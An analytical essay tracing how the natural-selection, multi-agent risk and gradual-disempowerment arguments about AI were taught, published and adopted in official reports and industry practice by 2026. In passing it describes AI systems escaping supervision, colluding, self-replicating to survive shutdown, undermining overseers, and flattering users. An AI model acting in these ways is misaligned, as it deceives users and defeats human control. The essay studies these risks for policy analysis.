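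The chapters on complex systems and collective action make up about a quarter of the printed textbook. The collective action chapter is the longest, at 84 pages, compared with 61 for single-agent safety. A student who began with this book would have met the study of many systems together as a normal part of AI safety, which it was not in 2020.

Students also met a more confident version of the selection argument than the paper's readers had. According to the summary in AI Safety, Ethics, and Society's *Evolutionary Pressures*, they should expect, by default, selfish AI systems "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction rather than human wellbeing". The three review questions that follow require students to explain how evolutionary ideas apply outside biology, why AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions and why selection might promote selfishness, but not to give any objections.

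The model answer on selfishness also contains a weak step. It says that individual organisms can evolve to be altruistic, for example towards relatives, but that selection on AI acts on information, where no similar mechanism exists. Yet a gentle dog also carries genes that spread because they were good at spreading. Selfishness in the information that gets copied does not imply selfish behaviour in the animal that carries it, as Boudry and Friederich (2024) pointed out, and the same holds for a computer program. Their article appeared in September 2024, after the textbook's first online course had begun.

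Hendrycks's lecture slides are blunter still. He states his central claim on one slide as "Advanced AIs will be selfish", because natural selection "will dominate" the choice of the most influential AIs. On the next slide, he argues only that natural selection "may be a dominant force", which is too tentative a premise to make the conclusion certain. A lecturer might simplify like this to make a claim easy to remember, and may well add the caveats aloud.

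By June 2025 the Center had used the book to teach more than 500 students online, according to Smith (2025), in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*. This audience was far smaller than *TIME*'s but much more attentive. The course has nine weeks of discussion groups and four weeks of project work, at about five hours a week, or roughly 65 hours in all. The figure of 500 doesn't measure how many students finished the course or what they thought of the selection argument by the end.

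The book may also have made Hendrycks more credible to people who never took the course. His biography in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) mentions that he has advised the UK government and given invited talks at OpenAI and Google. The talks were about AI safety in general, so they are not evidence that either company accepted the selection argument.

### Forty-four names on a report

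The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote for specialists and officials from the start. Its researchers organised the report after discussions in 2023 with members of the UK's AI safety task force, which later became the AI Security Institute. Some of the case studies came from a hackathon the Foundation held that year with Apart Research, a safety research organisation.

Lewis Hammond, the Foundation's research director, presented the unfinished report to a workshop of safety researchers, apparently in late 2023. Hammond's case had three steps:

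1. Advanced AI agents will soon interact in large numbers, including where the stakes are high.
2. This creates different kinds of risk from those of a single agent.
3. Too few people are working on these risks, although there are many ways to make progress.

This version of the argument includes no malicious AI and no estimate of how likely any harm is. Its first two steps are also much easier to accept than a prediction that AIs will turn selfish. It suited the audience because researchers who already worked on single systems could agree with it without changing their views.

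Hammond told the workshop that the Foundation was about to propose multi-agent safety tests for the institute the UK government was setting up. He asked the researchers for ideas about what to test, and invited them to comment on a draft and apply for grants. The talk is good evidence that the Foundation hoped to influence official testing, but it doesn't show that officials had asked for such tests.

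The talk listed eight risk factors, including "issues with training data". The published report lists seven and discusses bad habits learned from human data under "selection pressures", which helps to explain why it uses "selection" so broadly. "Emergent behavior" in the talk became "emergent agency" in the report. The report doesn't explain the change, but Kulveit led that section, and the new term fits his work on groups that act as agents.

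The Foundation recruited heavily among academics who study evolution and complex systems, and they led much of the analysis. The Anh Han, who had modelled the race between AI developers, co-led the section on selection pressures. Wolfram Barfuss led the section on destabilising dynamics, Tomáš Gavenčiak led network effects, and Kulveit led emergent agency. People from the Prague group or from the academic research that preceded it therefore led or co-led the sections on four of the seven risk factors. Kasirzadeh advised on every section, and Rahwan on three.

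The report has 44 authors. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and one at Meta, and most of the rest worked at universities or safety organisations. Hammond and colleagues warn that, because the list is so long, "authorship does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report". The contents also do not necessarily reflect the views of the authors' employers, the Foundation, its trustees or its funders.

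The description of who did what supports that warning. Of the seven people from Google DeepMind, two co-led the section on conflict and five advised on particular sections. The names show that people at these companies thought the subject worth some of their time, but are weaker evidence about any single claim, such as one about selection.

The report addresses officials largely in terms of tools they already have. Stock exchanges, for example, use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too sharply, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require similar pauses between interacting AI systems. They also ask who should pay when several agents together cause harm that nobody intended. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, might settle how to divide the damages,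 but it would not help if the law held none of the developers or users responsible. An official could work on either problem without first deciding whether AI threatens human survival.

### A position paper and a newspaper article

The Prague group and its co-authors put their case to machine learning researchers at ICML in 2025. The conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), is a position paper, which ICML's call for submissions defines as an argument for a viewpoint, in contrast to a research paper, which reports new results. Reviewers, who need not agree with the position, assess whether the paper states it clearly, supports it with reasoning and evidence, and is likely to start a useful discussion.

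Position papers at ICML must meet the conference's usual standards of scholarship and discuss at least one serious opposing view in the main text. They go through the same double-blind review as other papers, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Acceptance therefore shows that reviewers found the argument competent and important enough for the field to hear. It doesn't establish that gradual disempowerment is likely, and ICML doesn't claim that it does. Citing the paper as "peer-reviewed research" showing that people will lose control would misuse it.

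ICML's rules probably influenced the title of "Gradual Disempowerment". The first version, from January, had the subtitle "Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development", which describes a topic. ICML requires position papers to state their position in the title, and the new version is titled "Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment". The abstract still says only that the process "could" lead to a catastrophe.

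David Duvenaud, a co-author and a professor at the University of Toronto, took the argument to a general audience that spring in a *Guardian Weekly* article, *Will AI make us obsolete?* (Duvenaud, 2025). He notes that most big AI laboratories have a team working out how rogue AIs might escape supervision or secretly collude against humans. He then turns to a "more mundane" danger, that people become obsolete. He writes that this happens by default if AI and robots keep improving, with no plot necessary.

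The contrast made the argument sound reasonable to readers who were tired of hearing about killer robots. It also set gradual disempowerment apart from collusion between AIs, which the Cooperative AI Foundation treats as one of three main failure modes. A *Guardian* reader would not have guessed that the two campaigns were related, although Kulveit had helped write for both.

Hendrycks had asked *TIME*'s readers to imagine a chief executive, whereas Duvenaud wrote about the reader's own life. *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary from the Schwartz Reisman Institute at his university, quotes his prediction that "you'll hear of friends losing jobs" and struggling to find new ones. He also predicts that companies will stop hiring because they expect better AI workers next year, and that readers will spend more and more of their own working time accepting suggestions from a charming AI assistant.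 The article also recommends tracking AI's influence, regulating it, helping people to organise and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole.

Economists can check the article's predictions about jobs within a few years, which is an advantage over a warning about superintelligent AI. But those predictions are about automation, and all of them could come true in a country whose citizens kept full control of their government and voted themselves a share of the profits. The article's larger claim, about losing control of civilisation, requires the argument that states and markets serve people mainly because they depend on them.

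Duvenaud put that part more strongly in a podcast interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that human control over states is already very weak in many ways, most obviously in a country like North Korea. The paper starts from the claim that states serve people fairly well today. Both can be true if governments treat people well because they need them, rather than because voters can force them to. A listener who thinks that elections work well will find the podcast version harder to accept.

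Press coverage was calmer than it had been for the selection argument, though one headline about each argument is far too little to show how journalists in general responded. The Decoder's *Study warns* referred to "creeping AI development", explained the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment, and reported that preventing hostile goals in AI would not be enough. However, it called the paper a study, which may have led some readers to expect new data.

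### From "will" to "can"

The table compares the central claims.

| Work | Main audience | Cause of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's 2023 paper | Researchers | Competition among companies and militaries | The most successful agents "will likely have undesirable traits" |
| Hendrycks's slides | Students | Natural selection | "Advanced AIs will be selfish" |
| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | Researchers and officials | Selection pressures, one factor of seven | They "can lead to undesirable behaviour" |
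| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Machine learning researchers | AI replacing human labour and thought | It "could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence" |

The stronger and softer wordings of the selection claim were in use at the same time. Hammond had already made selection one factor among eight in late 2023, the year of Hendrycks's paper, and Hendrycks was still teaching the strong version in 2024. The dates don't support the idea that advocates softened a frightening claim until respectable institutions would listen. The main change was that other groups, with other theories, published prominent work of their own.

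The selection argument lost its central place, though. Hammond and colleagues cite Hendrycks's paper as one of four references for a sentence about agents with opposed goals. The ICML abstract describes the problem as people losing their role in the economy, culture and the state, and doesn't mention natural selection, selfishness or even competition. The full argument still relies heavily on competition, so someone who reads only the abstract may not realise that one country or company might be unable to stop the process alone.

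The milder wording may have helped the arguments reach new audiences, but no survey or experiment seems to have compared how readers respond to "natural selection" and "gradual disempowerment". AI agents also became much more common between 2023 and 2025, which would have made warnings about large numbers of them more believable regardless of wording.

The change in wording also affected what evidence could count against the claims. If customers kept choosing honest, obedient assistants for ten years, that would be strong evidence against the prediction that advanced AIs will be selfish, even on Hendrycks's very broad definition of the word. It would not refute the claim that selection pressures can lead to bad behaviour, because a single example is enough to make that claim true. Pilgrim and colleagues have arguably supplied one with their market in which short, wrong answers drove out accurate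 ones.

Hammond and colleagues partly make up for this by breaking the subject into smaller questions that researchers can test. For example, they suggest studying the intensity of selection, or how quickly agents copy successful rivals and users replace one agent with another. Scientists have measured this in other populations, but results from one setting don't apply well to others. Measuring it for AI products would give a real value for the growth advantage, which was set at 1.2 per cycle in the earlier example. It would not show which traits help sales, which Hendrycks had at least tried to predict.

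Gradual disempowerment is easier to observe in its early stages, since governments already publish figures on wages and employment. The claim that it would be "effectively irreversible" is harder to test. If workers' share of income fell for ten years, supporters and critics could still disagree about whether the decline was permanent. To settle this in advance, they would have to agree on a level of influence below which people could no longer recover, and the abstract doesn't propose one.

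## How far the arguments were adopted by late 2026

By late 2026, official reports on AI discussed multi-agent risk by name, and Google DeepMind was helping to fund research on it. The main international report on AI safety included gradual disempowerment, but only as a speculative possibility. That report barely covered the selection argument, though it accepted one of the argument's premises, that competition can make AI companies less careful. There is little public evidence that any of these three ideas had changed how companies decide whether a model is safe to release.

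### Citation, category and practice

A passing citation is the weakest sign of adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites Hendrycks's paper on natural selection once, as one of six references for the statement that loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity and speed. The statement does not mention the paper's evolutionary argument.

The same report lists multi-agent failure as a named category, beside familiar problems such as "hallucinations", in which a model makes up facts. This matters more because an official who works through the list has to consider multi-agent failure, even without having read any research on it.

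Changes in practice are the hardest to find, and the clearest example concerns a different danger. In 2025, several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A multi-agent equivalent would be for a company to test its shopping agent among other companies' agents, find that together they kept prices high, and change the product or hold it back.

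### One report, four ideas

The *International AI Safety Report* is a good source for judging official adoption. World leaders asked for it at a 2023 summit in Britain, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 edition, and the UK AI Security Institute helped run its secretariat. The report summarises evidence but doesn't recommend policies, and the governments involved need not agree with it.

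The table shows what became of the three arguments in the 2026 edition, along with the academic work on races between developers.

| Idea | Where it appears | Treatment | Cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risk | Under reliability, with its own heading | New kinds of failure, with limited evidence from deployed systems | Hammond and colleagues, among others |
| Gradual disempowerment | In a paragraph on missing evidence about human autonomy | "highly speculative" | Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh |
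| Selection among AI systems | In one string of references | Not explained | Hendrycks |
| Competition among developers | Under market failures, with its own heading | Careful firms may lose ground to careless ones | Han and colleagues, among others |

On multi-agent risk, Bengio and colleagues adopted the Cooperative AI Foundation's vocabulary. They write that groups of agents can fail through miscoordination, conflict or undesired collusion, the three failure modes in the report by Hammond and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues add that agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way at once.

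The argument behind the vocabulary was adopted less fully. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as how far a system functions as its developer or user intended. By that definition, a petrol station's pricing program that has learned to keep prices high is reliable, since its owner wanted higher profits. The category suits miscoordination, where agents fail their own users, but it does not easily cover harm to outsiders from agents that all work as intended. The report's list of documented problems names only miscoordination and conflict. Its example, the failure to manage shared resources, comes from Piatti and co-authors' simulations of lakes and pastures, not from any product in use.

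Less of the gradual disempowerment argument was adopted. Bengio and colleagues cite "Gradual Disempowerment" for the claim that people whose decision-making skills decline may become worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors, which could make institutions less accountable. This is a small step in the paper's argument, and they leave out its central claim, that states and markets may stop serving people once they no longer need people's work and taxes.

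There is little evidence for even the small step. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI support for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. That loss of skill is real, but a hospital could reverse it with training, and it is weak evidence about anyone's political influence.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, distinguished "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine their overseers, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to supervise properly. Passive loss of control resembles the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the report probably owed little to that paper, which came out the same month. The 2026 edition sets passive loss of control aside in a footnote. The most likely reason is that the report's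 scope had narrowed to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and passive loss of control depends at least as much on how widely people use AI as on how capable the best model is.

The argument about gradual disempowerment had supporters in the 2026 writing group, including Kasirzadeh and both Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Hammond and Hendrycks were only informal reviewers. If membership in the group determined how much space an idea got, gradual disempowerment should have received more than multi-agent risk. The overlap also makes the citation weaker evidence of outside approval, though the list of names doesn't show who wrote which passage.

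### Competition without evolution

The treatment of Hendrycks is more surprising, because Bengio and colleagues accept much of what he wrote about competition. They say that a firm that delays a model to test it further risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and that countries may face the same choice. They support this with three papers that Han co-wrote, including the one that models a race between careful and careless teams. None of these papers measures how much caution costs a real company, so Bengio and colleagues are right to say only that firms "may" suffer for it.

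They leave out the next step in the argument, from careless companies to AI systems with worse characters. They also cite Hendrycks's *Overview*, but on other points, such as why people might deliberately direct an AI to escape control. They covered only evidence published before December 2025, so they could not include the market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues or the debate over *Evolvable AI*, which came later.

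Official testing comes closest to the selection argument in its work on self-copying. Bengio and colleagues list "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the abilities that could lead to loss of control, and define it as making or maintaining copies or variants of oneself. Copies that vary and make further copies would come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. But Bengio and colleagues treat the ability only as a way for one system to survive being switched off.

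In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on tasks a model would need to do to copy itself. Both did well at obtaining computing power but had more mixed results on other tasks, and models at that time could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The tests are directly relevant to the fear that AI could "go feral", but not to selection by customers, which can happen without a model escaping.

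### A code for models and a principle for agents

European rules concentrate on models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under EU law. It applies to models, not to the AI systems that businesses build from them, although developers must consider how others will integrate a model into such systems.

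The code names four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The risks raised by the three arguments are not among them. An appendix does list collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous. Hammond and colleagues had named the same three five months earlier, which suggests influence but doesn't prove it. The appendix also treats a property of a group as a property of one model. A developer can check whether its model is inclined to collude, but whether collusion actually raises prices depends on the other models it interacts with.

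The code's drafting history helps explain why it stops there. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts also counted infringements of fundamental rights among the main risks. The drafters later moved these to a secondary group because, they reasoned, a developer can't know every use that other businesses will make of its model, and those businesses should be responsible for those uses. The same reasoning would keep much of multi-agent risk, and nearly all of gradual disempowerment, out of any code written for developers, however serious the risks are.

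Reporting rules have a similar limit. A company that has signed the European Commission's code must make a first report within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The company must also give the incident's start and end dates, the chain of events, and its model's role. If electricity-trading agents from five companies together caused a blackout, each company would describe its own model's role, and regulators could, with considerable work, reconstruct the interaction from the five reports. Gradual disempowerment would give companies nothing to report, because it has no start date and is not caused by any single model.

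American law has taken a similar form. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that leading developers should identify and report. A bill proposed by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is, which the department could in principle interpret to include gradual loss of control.

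The strongest official recognition of multi-agent risk came from Singapore. In July 2026, the country's AI safety institute published the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which sets out research priorities and has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. "Multi-Agent Stability" is one of the companion's ten principles, in the part on testing and deployment. Another is that agents should have a traceable identity, which would help investigators find out whose agent did what. The research priorities include monitoring the whole AI ecosystem, as well as infrastructure and institutions for agents. The principles are voluntary, but a developer would have to do more to follow one on testing than to acknowledge a risk on a list.

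### What companies test for

AI companies test mainly for what a single model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three dangers that its members agree on: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, analyses six catastrophic risks. Chin includes weapons, cyberattacks and *sudden* loss of control because leading companies typically assess models for them. *Gradual* loss of control is in a separate group with environmental and geopolitical risks, included partly because people increasingly regard these as credible threats. This grouping fairly reflects the status of gradual disempowerment in September 2025, when researchers took it seriously but companies did not usually test for it.

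The companies' commitments on loss of control are also mostly about single systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* cites Google DeepMind's commitment to assess abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control" and OpenAI's discussion of loss of control in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Either company could pass every such assessment while its customers' agents took over more and more of the running of the economy.

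Some company data touches on people's dependence on AI. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is a large number of people given its hundreds of millions of users. This measurement is useful, but it concerns the wellbeing of individuals. Kulveit and colleagues wanted to track people's share of income, decisions and political influence, which no company can measure from its own chat logs.

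Google DeepMind has gone furthest on multi-agent risk. Its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced the joint funding call of up to $10 million that June. In it, the company acknowledges that it spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that "most safety evaluations analyze models in isolation". The company would probably have mentioned multi-agent safety tests if it already used them routinely, although a sponsor seeking research proposals has some reason to stress how much is missing.

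Google DeepMind has also published its own research. "Distributional AGI Safety" considers how very capable AI might arise from a network of specialised systems, none of which is generally capable alone. This is close to what Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. "AI Agent Traps" studies how hostile environments can exploit an agent. The company therefore meets half of the test for adoption by industry, which is to research the risk. There is much less evidence that it meets the other half, which is for multi-agent tests to affect which models it releases.

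The call's citations show how unevenly the three arguments have been adopted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* names three papers that inspired it: "Distributional AGI Safety", a programme thesis from the British funding agency ARIA on secure contracts between agents, and the Foundation's own 2025 report. It then lists 13 earlier works, including a 1986 book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and others by Manheim, by Critch and Krueger, and by Dafoe and colleagues. Hendrycks's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* are not on the list. The Foundation was bound to cite its own report, so the better evidence of adoption is that a large AI company and a government agency put their names to a call based on the Foundation's argument.

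### Journals and lecture rooms

Among scholars, the ranking is almost reversed. The selection argument did worst with governments and companies, but philosophers and biologists have debated it in leading journals. Most ideas about AI risk have not received that much scholarly attention, though much of it was hostile. The boldness of "natural selection favours AIs" may have helped it in journals, which welcome claims that people want to argue about, and hurt it in official summaries, which have more use for claims that few experts would dispute.

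The reach of Hendrycks's paper in teaching beyond the Center for AI Safety's own course is harder to judge. In February 2026, nearly three years after the paper appeared, a Johns Hopkins University group that studies deep learning in genomics held a talk on it. The group's members are well able to judge the paper's biology, so their interest carries some weight, but a single talk doesn't show that any of them were convinced.

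Gradual disempowerment has entered the technical literature as the slow end of a scale of how quickly people might lose control of AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety engineering method to the ways this might happen. Under the heading of speed, it cites Kulveit and colleagues, together with Kasirzadeh, for the point that a loss of control could take years. This is accurate but omits the most distinctive claim Kulveit and colleagues made, that people could lose control even if every AI did as it was told. An engineer who learns from them only that the process may be slow will keep looking for a component that fails.

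Chin makes more use of the multi-agent argument, applying it to every risk. One of the seven dimensions in Chin's analysis is whether a risk comes from a single agent or cannot be traced to any one agent. For the second kind, Chin recommends mapping the links between agents and modelling threats to the group as a whole.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* found that researchers in the field had given the most attention to unintended, active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers without being designed to. The 2026 edition has the same emphasis. The adoption described above therefore does not mean that researchers had shifted most of their effort.

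### What governance frameworks still lack

In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published a memo based on a workshop it held in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. *New Memo* says that agents from different organisations create system-wide risks that current governance and risk management frameworks "are not equipped to contend with". It identifies a need for shared terminology, better ways to evaluate agents, and clearer mechanisms for oversight and accountability.

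The official documents describe multi-agent failure in different terms, which supports the case for shared terminology. Bengio and colleagues file it under reliability, the European code includes it among the tendencies of a model, and the Singapore companion report calls for stability. A developer who followed all three might check that its agents complete their tasks, that its model isn't inclined to collude, and that a group of agents doesn't become unstable. A system could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

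The memo proposes action in five areas, which can be illustrated with the restaurant assistants that book every table in town. Standard identities for agents would let a restaurant see whose assistants were overbooking. Tests in a simulated town would let a developer discover the problem before launch. Continuous monitoring could detect a surge of bookings and slow it automatically, since a human would notice too late. A reporting system would alert other towns while the trouble was still local. Finally, liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards would make it expensive to sell an assistant that behaves like this.

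That last proposal is close to a remedy for harmful selection, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement doesn't use the word "selection". If large customers refuse to buy assistants that overbook, developers will stop copying those assistants and copy better-behaved ones instead. Officials can adopt a purchasing standard without having a view on evolution, so the remedies may influence policy more than the selection argument does.

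The Foundation exists to promote work on the problem, so it is not a neutral judge of how large the gap is. It thanks Joel Leibo, who co-wrote its 2025 report, and Zhijing Jin, who co-wrote the study of simulated lakes, among others, for contributions and comments. But Google DeepMind's statement about testing models in isolation and a European code written for developers of single models support the memo's diagnosis.

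### Would agents have forced the subject anyway?

Much of this attention might have come without the four groups. Companies released many more AI agents in 2025, and some of their products contain several. In one system Anthropic has described, for instance, a lead agent divides a research question among several others. If one of these makes a mistake, the rest may build on it, so the developer has to deal with a multi-agent problem to make the product work. Google has published standards for how agents communicate and make payments, and Anthropic has published one for connecting them to outside tools. The commercial value of these standards was clear without any theory of catastrophic risk.

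However, commercial pressure would not have led companies to study every question. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, most current cases involve teams of agents run by a single organisation, while ecosystems of agents with different owners are only beginning to appear. An organisation has good reason to stop its own agents from getting in each other's way, because it is harmed when they do. But if rival sellers' agents keep prices high, the sellers profit from the higher prices their customers pay. One would therefore expect industry to study miscoordination without outside prompting but neglect collusion.

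The references in the 2026 report fit this expectation. Bengio and colleagues cite six works on errors that spread from one agent to another, most of them technical studies of how multi-agent systems fail or how to monitor them. They cite only Hammond and colleagues on collusion, a concern for which they say evidence is limited. A few citations can't show what would have happened without the Foundation's report, but they suggest that it mattered most for risks that no company had a reason to study.

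The claims about jobs in the gradual disempowerment argument would have spread without Kulveit and colleagues. In the official report, Bengio and colleagues devote a section to the labour market, where they discuss income moving from workers to the owners of capital, and the possibility that wages and employment fall a great deal if AI outperforms people at nearly everything. They attribute these ideas to economists and do not cite Kulveit and colleagues there. The data they had was mixed. Studies from the United States and Denmark found no effect on overall employment, while others found fewer jobs for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Economists would have collected such figures without the Prague group's work, but they were less likely to ask whether a state would still listen to citizens whose taxes it no longer needed. The official report does not address that question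 either.

The spread of agents puts even less pressure on anyone to think about selection, because developers can deal with most bad traits one at a time. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe models that flatter users by giving them the answers they seem to want instead of accurate ones, and note that training can reward unwanted behaviour by mistake. A developer who accepts this explanation will correct the training, and doesn't need to ask whether flattering models outsell honest ones unless its users start leaving for a flattering model.
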